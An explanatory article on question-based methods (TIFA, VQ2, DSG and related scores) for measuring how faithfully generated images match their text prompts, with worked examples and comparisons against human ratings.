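# Question-Based Aids for Judging Whether Generated Images Match Their Prompts

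## What does it mean for a generated image to match its prompt?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The picture often omits or alters part of the prompt, for example by leaving out an object or putting a colour on the wrong thing. Prompt faithfulness is how fully and correctly an image shows what its prompt describes. Developers measure it to compare models and to train better ones, and for a long time they relied on human raters to judge the match. Since about 2023, a family of methods has split the prompt into small questions, such as whether there is a dog and whether the dog is brown, and used a vision model to answer them from the image.

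A model given the prompt "two brown dogs beside a red bicycle" might return a sharp, well-lit picture of two brown dogs on a lawn, with no bicycle. The picture itself is fine, but it matches only about half of the prompt.

An image's beauty and realism are separate from how well it matches its prompt, and raters can judge them separately if the questions do not mix them. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to rate each image from 1 to 5 on "alignment", how well it matches the text, and on "fidelity", how much it looks like a real photograph, regardless of the prompt. The best-qualified workers gave images from the model Stable Diffusion an average of 4.18 for alignment and only 2.65 for fidelity, while they gave real photographs 4.81 and 4.58. The sample was small (100 generated images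 and 100 real ones), but a gap that wide is unlikely to be noise.

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced one of the first question-based methods, told raters to count the elements in the prompt, count how many the image misses or gets wrong, and treat everything that depends on a missing object as missing too. Suppose the prompt asks for two brown dogs beside a red bicycle, and the image has no bicycle. A rater might list six elements: dogs, two, brown, bicycle, red and beside. The last three are missing, and the rule gives an image that misses half its elements 3 out of 5. But a rater who also counts the "a" in "a red bicycle" as a statement of number finds four of seven missing, which is more than half, so the rating drops to 2. Even with a careful definition, then, the rating can depend on how the rater divides the prompt into elements.

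### One number for the whole image

The automatic measure that question-based methods tried to improve on is CLIPScore. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it for judging captions of existing photographs, and researchers working on image generation later borrowed it for the reverse problem. It uses CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP turns a text into a vector of 512 numbers and an image into another vector of the same length. Its training pulls the vectors of a true pair towards the same direction and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors then serves as a measure of similarity:

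CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(text vector, image vector), 0)

The factor of 2.5 is for convenience. Hessel and colleagues mostly saw cosines between 0 and about 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1.

Suppose the picture of the dogs has a cosine of 0.28 and so a CLIPScore of 0.70. A picture with a red bicycle and one black dog might also score 0.70, and nobody could tell from the number alone which picture lacks the bicycle. Hu and colleagues suspect that details are lost because the method reduces the whole text and the whole image to one representation each before comparing them. What counts as a high score also depends on the kind of picture. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, point out that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but rather high for pixel art.

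CLIPScore is sensitive to some details. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions for the same photograph, one true and one with a single noun swapped ("bicycle" for "motorcycle", for example). It scored the true caption higher 87% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This test is easier than judging generated images, because both captions belong to one photograph and the score's shifting scale doesn't affect the comparison. Otani and colleagues found that CLIPScore was saturated on generated images. The best models' images scored as high as real photographs, but raters in the same study still thought the real photographs matched their captions better.

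Researchers still report CLIPScore, often beside a newer score. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) presents a technique for prompts that image models tend to get wrong. The technique changed CLIPScore little but raised VQAScore, which comes from a single yes/no question about the whole prompt. The paper attributes this difference to the images improving in fine detail while keeping the same overall meaning.

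### Asking about the parts

A question-based check needs two abilities. A language model supplies the first: from the prompt alone, without the image, it produces a list of questions and the answers that a faithful image would give. For the dogs these might be:

- Are there dogs?
- Are there two dogs?
- Are the dogs brown?
- Is there a bicycle?
- Is the bicycle red?
- Are the dogs beside the bicycle?

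The second ability, sight, comes from a visual question answering (VQA) model, which answers questions about an image. If the VQA model gets everything right, it returns three "yes" and three "no". The question-based score is the share of answers that match the expected ones, here 3/6. This score alone is no more informative than a CLIPScore, but unlike CLIPScore, the method also lists the answer to each question, including a "no" for the bicycle.

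A poor language model leaves out a question or adds one about something not in the prompt, and a poor VQA model gives a wrong answer to a good question. Both errors change the score, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell them apart.

In 2023 the VQA model was usually a specialised system. Hu and colleagues, for example, used GPT-3 to write the questions and a vision model called mPLUG to answer them. General multimodal models now answer the questions. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) has two of them, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, answer the same set independently. Some recent methods use one model for both jobs. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) instructs a single model to break the prompt into questions and then answer each from the image. *DEPICT* (2026) also uses one model, but gives it a separate instruction for answering, to "use only the visual evidence in the image". This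 precaution is sensible, since *FineGRAIN* (2025) reports that vision models judged certain kinds of error less accurately when they received the original prompt along with the image, because they became more likely to confirm that the image was accurate.

None of this started with pictures. The idea comes from checking summaries of text, where, as Cho and colleagues recount, people first did the question answering by hand and automatic versions followed around 2019 and 2020. One of these is QAGS, from Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. It works in three steps:

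1. A model generates questions from the summary.
2. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source article.
3. The score is the average similarity between the paired answers.

(FEQA, another method from 2020, has the same three steps, according to the survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021).) In one example, a machine-written summary of a rugby report credited Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season, but the report attributed that try to Joel Moon. When asked who scored their first try of the season, the answering model returned Sinfield from the summary and Moon from the report, and the mismatch exposed the error.

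Older measures of summary quality count the words and phrases that two texts share, but a sentence and its negation share nearly all their words. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the question-based measure QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements of correctness, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The best word-counting measure reached 0.30. On a second set of summaries, which reworded their articles much more freely, QAGS reached 0.17 and the best word-counting measure 0.13.

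Wang and colleagues said that their framework, QAGS, would suit any medium for which a question-answering model exists, including images. Hu and colleagues applied the idea to images by treating the prompt as a summary of the image. QAGS gives full marks to a summary that covers only part of an article, as long as that part is right. Likewise, if the prompt describes two brown dogs and a red bicycle, an image that shows them along with a cat gets full marks, because the questions come from the prompt and none of them is about a cat.

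### How people rate the match

Researchers check all these scores against human ratings, which take different forms. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected four forms of rating for images from the same four models. In total, 40 people gave about 108,000 answers over 2,675 hours.

| Form of rating | What the rater does | Result for the picture of two dogs |
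|---|---|---|
| Likert rating | Picks a number from 1 (inconsistent) to 5 (consistent), or "unsure" | One number, perhaps 3 |
| Word-level rating | Marks each word of the prompt as shown, not shown or unsure | "Beside", "a", "red" and "bicycle" not shown; 3 of 7 words left |
| Rater-answered questions | Answers the questions that a language model generated from the prompt | "Yes" to three questions, "no" to three |
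| Side-by-side rating | Picks the better match of two images made from one prompt, or "unsure" | Depends on the other image |

The Likert rating is quick and familiar, but Wiles and colleagues note that it is unclear what a 2 means unless someone defines it. Marking every word of the prompt took their raters about 30 seconds longer per image, but it recorded where the image failed to match.

In the method Wiles and colleagues label DSG(H), a human rater answers the questions instead of a VQA model. The rater can also mark a question as invalid if it contradicts another, or as unsure if it is a matter of taste or needs knowledge the rater lacks. But the rater does not choose the questions, so any flaw in the list affects the rating.

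Choosing between two images is easier than judging one on its own, and Otani and colleagues say that it tends to give more consistent ratings. They still preferred absolute ratings, because an image can win a comparison just because the other image is poor. If the picture of the two dogs were compared with one of a single black dog and a red bicycle, reasonable people could pick either, and their choice would not show why.

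### Correlation and agreement

To find out whether an automatic score tracks human ratings, researchers usually compute a rank correlation, which compares the order of the images under the two measures. Imagine four images for the dog prompt:

| Image | Average human rating | Question-based score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 0.7 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 |

The raters' order is A, B, C, D and the score's order is A, C, B, D. Spearman's correlation uses the differences in rank. B and C are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the formula 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), with n = 4 images, gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's correlation uses pairs of images. The two orders agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one (B and C), which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Both measures run from −1, for a reversed order, through 0,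 for no relation, to 1. Kendall's correlation is usually lower than Spearman's on the same data, so comparing one paper's Spearman with another's Kendall is a mistake. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. Halving every score in the table would leave both correlations unchanged, although the best image would then score 0.45.

Raters also disagree among themselves, and a score can hardly be expected to track people who do not track each other. The usual measure of inter-rater agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

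alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when raters disagree more than they would by chance. Because alpha corrects for chance, the same rate of disagreement can give very different values, depending on how common each answer is. Suppose two raters answer yes/no questions and differ on 10% of them. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, chance would produce disagreement on 50% of the questions, and alpha is 0.8. If 90% of all answers are "yes", chance would produce disagreement on only about 18%, and alpha is about 0.44.

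Alpha depends on the wording of the scale and the choice of prompts as well as on the raters. When Otani and colleagues replaced generic labels on the alignment scale with more specific ones, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.26. In their main study, it was 0.48 for ordinary photo captions and 0.19 for deliberately difficult prompts.

### Replacing the rater or helping the rater

People use question-based checks in two ways. One is to replace human raters. Wiles and colleagues describe human annotation as slow and expensive and present automatic scores as a replacement for it. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) is a recent example. A model judge (a model that does a rater's job) answers an average of 18 questions per prompt, and the share of "yes" answers becomes a reward for training the image model.

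In the other use, a person still judges the image but is given the questions, sometimes with a model's answers. Wang and colleagues already valued QAGS partly because its questions and answers indicate which words of a summary are wrong and why. Cho and colleagues argue that a question about a single fact is easier for "the VQA model or person answering it".

Evidence that a method can replace human raters does not show that it helps them. To test replacement, researchers compare the method's score with ratings from people who worked without it. To test help, they need to compare people who have the aid with people who do not, and check both groups against a trusted judgement of the same images. A method can pass the first test and fail the second, because errors that cancel out in the score can still mislead someone who reads the answers. Suppose the VQA model wrongly answers "no" for the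 brown dogs and "yes" for the bicycle, but gets the other four answers right. The score is still 3/6, as it should be, but a rater who sees the answers may accept without looking that the picture contains a bicycle, an error that researchers call over-reliance. A method can also fail the first test and pass the second. If the questions are good but the VQA model is very inaccurate, the score is useless, yet a person who answers the same questions without seeing the model's answers might judge the image better for having them.

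## How does a prompt become questions, and the answers a score?

TIFA turns a prompt into a score without a person writing any of the questions. The results below come from 2023 models, so they don't show how accurate such scores are today. Many later methods keep TIFA's sequence of steps but change one or two of its parts.

### Writing the questions

GPT-3 writes everything in one pass. Hu and colleagues worked through 15 prompts by hand and put these examples before each new prompt so that GPT-3 would continue the pattern.

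1. GPT-3 lists the prompt's elements, which are its noun phrases, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, plus other phrases of up to three words. From "A photo of three dogs" it should extract "photo", "three" and "dogs".
2. It puts each element into one of 12 categories: object, activity, animal (which includes people), food, counting, colour, material, spatial, location, shape, attribute or other.
3. It writes two questions about each element. One is a yes/no question to which a faithful image gives the answer "yes". The other is a multiple-choice question with the element itself as the answer.

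The categories let a developer see, for example, that an image model handles colours well but counts badly, though they don't affect the score. Using two forms of question makes the result depend less on how GPT-3 words either one.

For "two brown dogs beside a red bicycle", the output might look like this:

| Element | Category | Yes/no question | Multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | animal | Are there dogs? | What animals are these? (dogs, cats, horses, foxes) |
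| two | counting | Are there two dogs? | How many dogs are there? (1, 2, 3, 4) |
| brown | colour | Are the dogs brown? | What colour are the dogs? (brown, black, white, grey) |
| bicycle | object | Is there a bicycle? | What is beside the dogs? (bicycle, car, bench, tree) |
| red | colour | Is the bicycle red? | What colour is the bicycle? (red, blue, green, black) |
| beside | spatial | Are the dogs beside the bicycle? | Where are the dogs? (beside, behind, on or under the bicycle) |

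### Filtering them

GPT-3 sometimes writes a question whose expected answer does not follow from the prompt. To catch these, a second language model, UnifiedQA, reads the prompt and answers every question without seeing an image. It answers once in its own words and once by picking from the choices. TIFA keeps the question only if the pick is exactly the answer GPT-3 expected and the free answer shares enough words with it. The measure of shared words is F1:

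F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the free answer that also occur in the expected one, and recall is the share of words in the expected answer that also occur in the free one. F1 has to exceed 0.7.

The filter is strict for short answers. Suppose the question is what is beside the dogs, and GPT-3's answer is "bicycle" but UnifiedQA's is "red bicycle". Precision is 1/2, recall 1 and F1 0.67, so the filter rejects a good question. The loss matters little here, because the yes/no question about the bicycle probably passes.

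People checked 1,000 of the questions that passed and found only seven unreasonable, for instance because no answer choice was correct. But they judged each question on its own, so the check could not show whether a list of questions repeats itself or leaves out part of the prompt.

### From answers to a score

The VQA model now answers the surviving questions from the image. As a formula, the share of expected answers is:

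TIFA score = (1/N) × Σ 1[VQA answer to question i = expected answer to question i]

N is the number of questions, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Take just the six yes/no questions for the picture of two brown dogs with no bicycle, and suppose that the VQA model makes one mistake:

| Question | Expected answer | True answer | VQA model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there dogs? | yes | yes | yes |
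| Are there two dogs? | yes | yes | yes |
| Are the dogs brown? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is there a bicycle? | yes | no | no |
| Is the bicycle red? | yes | no | **yes** |
| Are the dogs beside the bicycle? | yes | no | no |

The score is 4/6, or 0.67, when it should be 3/6. The model contradicts itself, since it finds no bicycle and then calls the bicycle red. But the formula treats each question separately, so the image gets credit for the colour of something it doesn't contain. (Under the human raters' rule for missing objects, it would get none.)

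Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. Four of the five VQA models that Hu and colleagues tried had no training in multiple choice, so they answered freely and a separate program picked the choice closest in meaning. If a question asked for the color of a bicycle and the model answered that there was no bicycle, the program would still have to choose red, blue, green or black.

### The benchmark

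Hu and colleagues released TIFA v1.0, a set of 4,081 prompts with 25,829 ready-made questions, so that developers could compare image models on the same questions. About half of the prompts are captions of real photographs from the COCO dataset. The rest come from earlier prompt collections and include scenes that no photograph shows, such as a blue apple. Two-thirds of the questions are yes/no, although the procedure is meant to make only half of them yes/no. The filter may be partly responsible, but some of the 15 worked examples also include only a yes/no question for an element.

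New prompts need new questions, and GPT-3's owner could change the model without notice, so Hu and colleagues also trained an open model, LLaMA 2, to write questions in the same style. The recommended VQA model, mPLUG, took about 1.6 seconds per image, which is fine for testing an image model but slow for filtering billions of training images.

Average scores on the benchmark rose from 58% for AttnGAN, an image model from 2017, to 82% for Stable Diffusion v2.1. Stable Diffusion v2.1 did well on materials (88.5%) and on animals and people (85.2%) but worse on counting (73.3%). Scores fell quickly once a prompt named more than five objects, animals, people or foods. Scores for real photographs did not fall this way when their captions named as many things, which is good evidence that the image models, not the VQA model, were failing on these prompts.

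Some category results are based on very few questions. The benchmark has 7,854 questions about objects but only 69 about shape. Stable Diffusion's shape score fell from 66.7% in v1.1 to 65.2% in v1.5, a difference of only one question.

### Comparing the score with human ratings

For the main validation study, Hu and colleagues generated 800 images by giving 160 prompts from the benchmark to each of five image models. Two graduate students from a group of 20 rated each image on a Likert scale, and the average of their two ratings became the human score. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with the human score.

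| Measure | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.33 |
| Best caption-based measure | 0.34 |
| TIFA with ViLT | 0.49 |
| TIFA with OFA | 0.50 |
| TIFA with GIT | 0.55 |
| TIFA with BLIP-2 | 0.56 |
| TIFA with mPLUG | 0.60 |

(A caption-based measure has one model describe the image and then compares that description with the prompt.)

All five TIFA rows used the same questions, so the difference in correlation, from 0.49 to 0.60, came from the VQA model alone. Even with the weakest VQA model, TIFA's correlation was well above CLIPScore's.

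The 0.60 is probably a little high, since it is the best of five results and Hu and colleagues recommended mPLUG partly because of it. The raters' instructions may matter more, because raters were told to count missed elements, which is nearly what TIFA does. People who rated by general impression might have agreed less with TIFA and more with CLIPScore, and this study cannot show how much of the gap would remain.

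### Whose mistake is it?

When a VQA model answers that there is no bicycle, either the bicycle is missing or the model failed to detect it. To tell these cases apart, Hu and colleagues had the same students answer 1,029 of the questions, covering 126 of the rated images. Two students answered each question, and a third answered if they disagreed. On multiple-choice questions, the students could also pick "none of the above", which the VQA models could not.

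mPLUG gave the same answer as people 84.5% of the time, and ViLT, the least accurate of the five, 76.1%. More accurate answers also made for better scores. TIFA scores from ViLT's answers had a correlation of 0.61 with scores from people's answers, and those from mPLUG's had 0.77.

If we trust people's answers, each question falls into one of four groups:

| | VQA model gives the expected answer | VQA model gives another answer |
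|---|---|---|
| **People give the expected answer** | The image is right and gets credit | The image is right but loses credit: a false alarm |
| **People give another answer** | The image is wrong but gets credit: a missed error | The image is wrong and loses credit |

Under 25% of mPLUG's unexpected answers were false alarms. In the rest, people also gave an unexpected answer, so the fault lay with the image or, rarely, with a bad question that the filter had missed.

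The 25% figure covers only the right-hand column. If a VQA model answers "red" when asked the colour of a bicycle that isn't in the image, it has given the expected answer, so its mistake falls in the left-hand column.

A rough calculation suggests that such mistakes were not rare. mPLUG disagreed with people on 15.5% of the questions. On the full benchmark, the same five image models scored between 76% and 82%, so 18% to 24% of the answers were unexpected. If the 126 images were similar to those in the full benchmark, false alarms made up at most about 6% of all questions, which leaves at least 9% for other disagreements. Some of these were missed errors. In others, the person and the model gave different unexpected answers, such as "none of the above" and "blue". The published figures do not separate these two kinds.

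### VQ2: the probability of "yes"

TIFA gives a "yes" the same credit whether the VQA model assigns it a high or low probability. Other methods from 2023 use the model's probabilities instead, including VQ2, from *What You See is What You Read?* (Yarom, Bitton and colleagues, 2023).

VQ2 starts from the answers, using a grammar program to pick out phrases in the prompt that could answer a question, such as "red bicycle". A language model trained to write questions then writes one for each phrase, such as "What are the dogs beside?" As in TIFA, another language model answers the question from the prompt alone, and VQ2 drops the question if that answer differs too much from the original phrase. VQ2's threshold, an F1 of 0.54, is lower than TIFA's, so a pair like "bicycle" and "red bicycle" would pass.

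VQ2 then combines each question with its answer to form a yes-or-no question, such as "is red bicycle true for what are the dogs beside? in this image?" The wording is ungrammatical, but the VQA model, PaLI, only has to give the probability of "yes". The VQ2 score is the average of these probabilities.

To test it, Yarom and colleagues assembled SeeTRUE, a collection of 31,855 image-text pairs, each labeled as matching or not. It includes both photographs and generated images, and some of its texts are near misses that a language model wrote by changing a detail, such as a knife to a spoon. For the parts that had no human labels, three crowd workers judged whether the image showed every detail of the text correctly. All three agreed on 80% of the pairs.

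A yes/no label calls for a different measure from rank correlation. Yarom and colleagues used ROC AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results on the three sets of generated images with human-written prompts:

| Test set | CLIP (a large version) | TIFA | VQ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | 59.2% | 73.4% | 82.6% |
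| EditBench | 67.1% | 67.8% | 73.6% |
| COCO captions | 58.8% | 72.0% | 83.4% |

VQ2 led on all three, while TIFA was hardly better than CLIP on EditBench. This doesn't prove that probabilities are better than right-or-wrong answers, because VQ2 also used different models to write and answer its questions. Yarom and colleagues suggest that its advantage may come from asking more questions and using models trained for each job.

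They compared three ways of answering within VQ2. When PaLI answered the open question and a text model compared its answer with the expected one, the average on EditBench was 70.9%. The average was 75.4% when PaLI also made the comparison, and 75.8% with the combined yes/no question. The last difference is tiny, but the combined question needs one run of PaLI instead of two.

Winoground, another part of SeeTRUE, is much harder. Each item has two photographs and two captions that differ only slightly, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A method passes only if it picks the right caption for each photograph and the right photograph for each caption. VQ2 passed 30.5% of the items, people 85.5% and random guessing 16.7%. TIFA passed 11.3%, less than guessing. A likely reason is that TIFA often gives both captions the same score and so picks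 neither. Its score is a share of a few questions, which can take only a few values.

In VQ2, the question least likely to be answered "yes" also indicates what is wrong with an image. Three of the paper's authors checked whether that question named the main mismatch, and a majority agreed that it did in 74% of cases on DrawBench and 80% on Winoground. They were judging their own method, so these figures deserve some caution.

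### The Decompositional-Alignment-Score: assertions and repairs

Singh and Zheng (2023), in *Divide, Evaluate, and Refine*, have GPT-4 split the prompt into assertions, such as "there is a bicycle". GPT-4 also rephrases each assertion as a question and records which words of the prompt it came from. A VQA model called BLIP-VQA gives a raw score to "yes" (a) and to "no" (b), and the method turns these into a number between 0 and 1:

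u = exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + exp(b/τ))

The constant τ, set to 0.9, controls how quickly u approaches 0 or 1. If a and b are equal, u is 0.5, and if the value for "yes" is 1.8 higher, u is about 0.88. The overall score is the average of u over all assertions. A user can give some assertions more weight, but Singh and Zheng mostly weighted them equally.

Suppose the six assertions about the dogs and the bicycle get these values:

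| Assertion | u |
|---|---|
| There are dogs | 0.98 |
| There are two dogs | 0.95 |
| The dogs are brown | 0.90 |
| There is a bicycle | 0.05 |
| The bicycle is red | 0.55 |
| The dogs are beside the bicycle | 0.10 |

The average is 0.59, closer to the correct 0.50 than TIFA's 0.67, because the VQA model was unsure about the red bicycle. If the model had been confidently wrong, with a u of 0.95, the average would be 0.66, almost the same as TIFA's.

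Singh and Zheng tested the score on 4,160 prompts with two to five main subjects, using 24,960 human ratings from 1 to 5. It tracked the ratings more closely than CLIP and similar whole-image measures did, whatever the number of subjects. Those measures can overlook a missing subject. For the prompt "pink trees and yellow car", they gave a high score to a picture of pink trees with no car. Singh and Zheng did not compare the score with TIFA, which was new at the time.

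Their main addition was to use the answers to repair the image. The method finds the assertion with the lowest value, gives its words more weight in the prompt and generates the image again. It repeats this for up to five rounds, stops early if the overall score reaches 0.8, and keeps the best image. In the strongest version, which also adjusted how the image model attended to each subject, people rated 74% of the images a perfect match, compared with 44% for plain Stable Diffusion and 66% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

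Repairs depend on correct answers. Singh and Zheng point out that a wrong "no" makes the method strengthen something the image already shows. Some assertions can't be checked from the image, such as whether a penguin is in a shopping mall "on a weekend". The method can also stop too early, because its stopping rule uses the average score. If five of six assertions get 0.96 and the last gets 0, the average is 0.80, and the method stops with something missing.

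### Newer versions

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* reports results for its image generation technique on Soft-TIFA, a descendant of TIFA that uses both an arithmetic and a geometric mean. The geometric mean of six values is the sixth root of their product, so a single value near zero lowers it sharply. For the six values in the table above, the arithmetic mean is 0.59 but the geometric mean is only 0.36. Under the geometric mean, two good dogs therefore do less to make up for a missing bicycle.

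*DEPICT* instead gets the expected answer by having its model answer each question from the prompt alone. The model also answers each question from the image, and the score reflects how well the two answers agree. DEPICT is tested on three sets of human judgements, which still include the ratings that Hu and colleagues collected in 2023.

Better models do not fix every step, however. TIFA's first step treats whatever the prompt mentions as something the image should show, which fails for figures of speech. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) gives the example of an island "shaped like a fat dragon". If the image wrongly contains an actual dragon, a question about the dragon still gets the expected answer. Ma, Yang and Chen had GPT-5.5 write TIFA-style questions for 40 figurative prompts, and 168 of the 200 images they scored from five image models got full marks. In their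 larger test of the same image models, only about a third of the images completely avoided drawing the figure of speech as a real object.

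## What makes a set of generated questions reliable?

A VQA model that answered every question correctly could still produce a misleading score. Suppose a language model turns "two brown dogs beside a red bicycle" into these four questions:

- Are there dogs?
- What animals are these?
- Are there two brown dogs?
- Is there a red bicycle?

For the picture of two brown dogs on a lawn, three of the four answers match the expected ones, so the score is 0.75, although the picture shows only half of what the prompt describes. The first two questions check the same thing, the last two each combine several facts, and no question asks whether the dogs are beside the bicycle.

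Cho and colleagues found faults like these in the questions of TIFA and VQ2, and designed the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) to prevent them. They set four requirements for a list of questions:

1. Each question asks about one fact. If the answer to "Is there a red bicycle?" is "no", the bicycle may be missing or it may be blue.
2. The questions cover everything in the prompt and nothing else.
3. No two questions ask the same thing, because a fact with two questions counts twice in the score.
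4. The list records which questions depend on others. "Is the bicycle red?" makes sense only if there is a bicycle.

The fourth requirement deals with contradictory answers, which VQA models often give. Given an image for the prompt "A car playing soccer", one model answered that there was no car and then that the car was playing soccer. These contradictions are more common with weaker image models, which leave out more objects.

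### From prompt to graph

DSG is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning in the 1960s inspired how it divides a sentence into simple propositions. Cho and colleagues call a proposition atomic if an image can show whether it is true and it can't be divided into smaller propositions of that kind. "There is a red bicycle" is not atomic, because it divides into "there is a bicycle" and "the bicycle is red".

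DSG writes each atomic proposition as a tuple, which is a short ordered list. The number of parts depends on the kind of proposition:

| Kind | Parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 1: the thing | (bicycle) |
| Global feature | 1: a feature of the whole image | (bright lighting) |
| Attribute | 2: the property and the thing | (red, bicycle) |
| Relationship | 3: the relation and the two things | (beside, dogs, bicycle) |

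A language model then builds the graph in three steps. It lists the prompt's tuples and numbers them, rewrites each tuple as a yes/no question, and notes for each tuple which others have to be true before the question makes sense. For the dogs and the bicycle, the result would be:

| No. | Tuple | Question | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (dogs) | Are there dogs? | none |
| 2 | (two, dogs) | Are there two dogs? | 1 |
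| 3 | (brown, dogs) | Are the dogs brown? | 1 |
| 4 | (bicycle) | Is there a bicycle? | none |
| 5 | (red, bicycle) | Is the bicycle red? | 4 |
| 6 | (beside, dogs, bicycle) | Are the dogs beside the bicycle? | 1 and 4 |

The graph of these questions has two starting points, the dogs and the bicycle. Arrows run from the dogs to "two" and "brown", and from the bicycle to "red". "Beside" has an arrow from each because it depends on both. A question at the start of an arrow is the parent of the one at its end. The arrows never form a loop, so no question can depend on itself.

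Cho and colleagues also tried having the model write the whole graph in one go, but three steps worked better. Each step has room for more than 20 worked examples, while the single instruction had room for fewer than 10. They only used an example if three experts agreed that its questions met the requirements. Unlike TIFA, DSG doesn't filter its questions afterwards. Instead, the first instruction tells the model not to repeat tuples or add any that the prompt doesn't explicitly describe.

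### Questions about missing things

Cho and colleagues write that if the answer to a parent question is "no", DSG skips the questions that depend on it. This could mean two things for the score. A skipped question could count as a failure, or it could drop out of the calculation altogether. Take the VQA model from the last section, which found no bicycle but said that the bicycle was red:

| Question | VQA model's answer | Graph ignored | Skipped questions fail | Skipped questions drop out |
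|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there dogs? | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Are there two dogs? | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Are the dogs brown? | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is there a bicycle? | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the bicycle red? | yes | 1 | 0 | – |
| Are the dogs beside the bicycle? | no | 0 | 0 | – |
| **Score** | | **4/6** | **3/6** | **3/4** |

DSG counts them as failures, so the score is 3/6. The paper's appendix states this rule, and *Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) Code*, by Cho, Hu and colleagues, implements it. The program asks the VQA model every question, sets a question's score to zero if any of its parents scored zero, and divides the sum of the scores by the total number of questions. Zeros can also pass down a chain. If the prompt had asked for apples in the bicycle's basket, a missing bicycle would set the basket question to zero, which would then set the apples question to zero.

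Counting skipped questions as failures matches the rule TIFA's human raters followed for missing objects. If skipped questions were excluded instead, a missing bicycle would count as only one failed question, however many details about it the prompt included.

The rule can make the score less accurate when the VQA model is wrong about a parent question. Suppose the image shows everything in the prompt, but the model overlooks the bicycle and answers the other five questions correctly. The score would be 5/6 without the graph but is 3/6 with it, because the correct answers about colour and position no longer count. The graph therefore works best if the model is better at finding objects than at judging their properties. This was true of PaLI, the strongest VQA model in the study, which agreed with people on 83% of questions about entities and 62% of those about attributes.

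### Testing the questions

To see how well the lists met the requirements, experts examined the questions for 30 of the 160 TIFA prompts from Hu and colleagues' validation study.

| Share of questions that | TIFA | VQ2's question generator | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask about one fact | 78.5% | 3.9% | 96.5% |
| are unique | 65.4% | 89.5% | 97.5% |

The experts also compared DSG's questions with tuples people had written by hand. The questions covered every tuple, and 92.2% of the questions matched one. Some of the unmatched questions were still good. For a prompt about a table topped with luggage and purses, DSG generated a question about whether the purses were on the table, which the human annotators had left implicit. For a prompt about giraffes "in their enclosure", it generated a worse question, about whether the enclosure was the giraffes' own, which can't be answered from a picture.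 The experts found all of the dependencies valid.

VQ2's 3.9% follows largely from its design, because a pair like "What are the dogs beside?" and "red bicycle" checks an object, a colour and a position at once. VQ2 still beat TIFA on all three test sets in the last section, so a method can evidently produce a good overall score without asking about one fact at a time. But if the probability of "yes" for "red bicycle" is low, a reader has to look at the picture to find out why.

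TIFA's uniqueness figure is low partly by design too, because TIFA aims for two questions about each element. Duplicates don't change the score if every fact has the same number of them, since 6/12 equals 3/6. But TIFA's filter removes questions unevenly. If it keeps both questions for each of the three facts about the dogs, but only one for each of the three facts about the bicycle, the picture without a bicycle scores 6/9 instead of 3/6.

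Thirty prompts is a small sample, so Cho and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to check the questions from all 160 prompts for duplicates. By its count, uniqueness was 73.4% for TIFA, 79.8% for VQ2's generator and 90.5% for DSG. These figures are less trustworthy than the experts' because GPT-3.5 judged partly by wording. In a list about a chair on a boat, it missed that "is this a boat?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" were duplicates. In another, it counted "Is the ostrich standing?" and "Is the ostrich on the couch?" as duplicates. DSG may also have had a slight advantage in both tests, since its worked examples seem to come from expert annotations of these same 160 prompts.

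### Do better questions make better scores?

Cho and colleagues collected new Likert ratings for the 800 images from TIFA's validation study. They then combined each set of questions with three VQA models. The table gives the Spearman correlations with the new ratings.

| VQA model | TIFA's questions | VQ2's questions | DSG's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG | 0.352 | 0.212 | 0.463 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.460 | 0.426 | 0.442 |
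| PaLI | 0.431 | 0.207 | 0.571 |

(The text of the paper gives the best result as 0.563, but Cho and colleagues' code prints 0.571, as in their table.)

DSG's questions did best with mPLUG and PaLI. With InstructBLIP, DSG and TIFA were effectively tied, with TIFA slightly ahead on Spearman's correlation and DSG on Kendall's (0.364 against 0.360). InstructBLIP's results also varied much less across question sets. It may handle complicated questions better because its developers trained it to follow many kinds of instruction. If so, the advantage of simple questions will shrink as VQA models improve.

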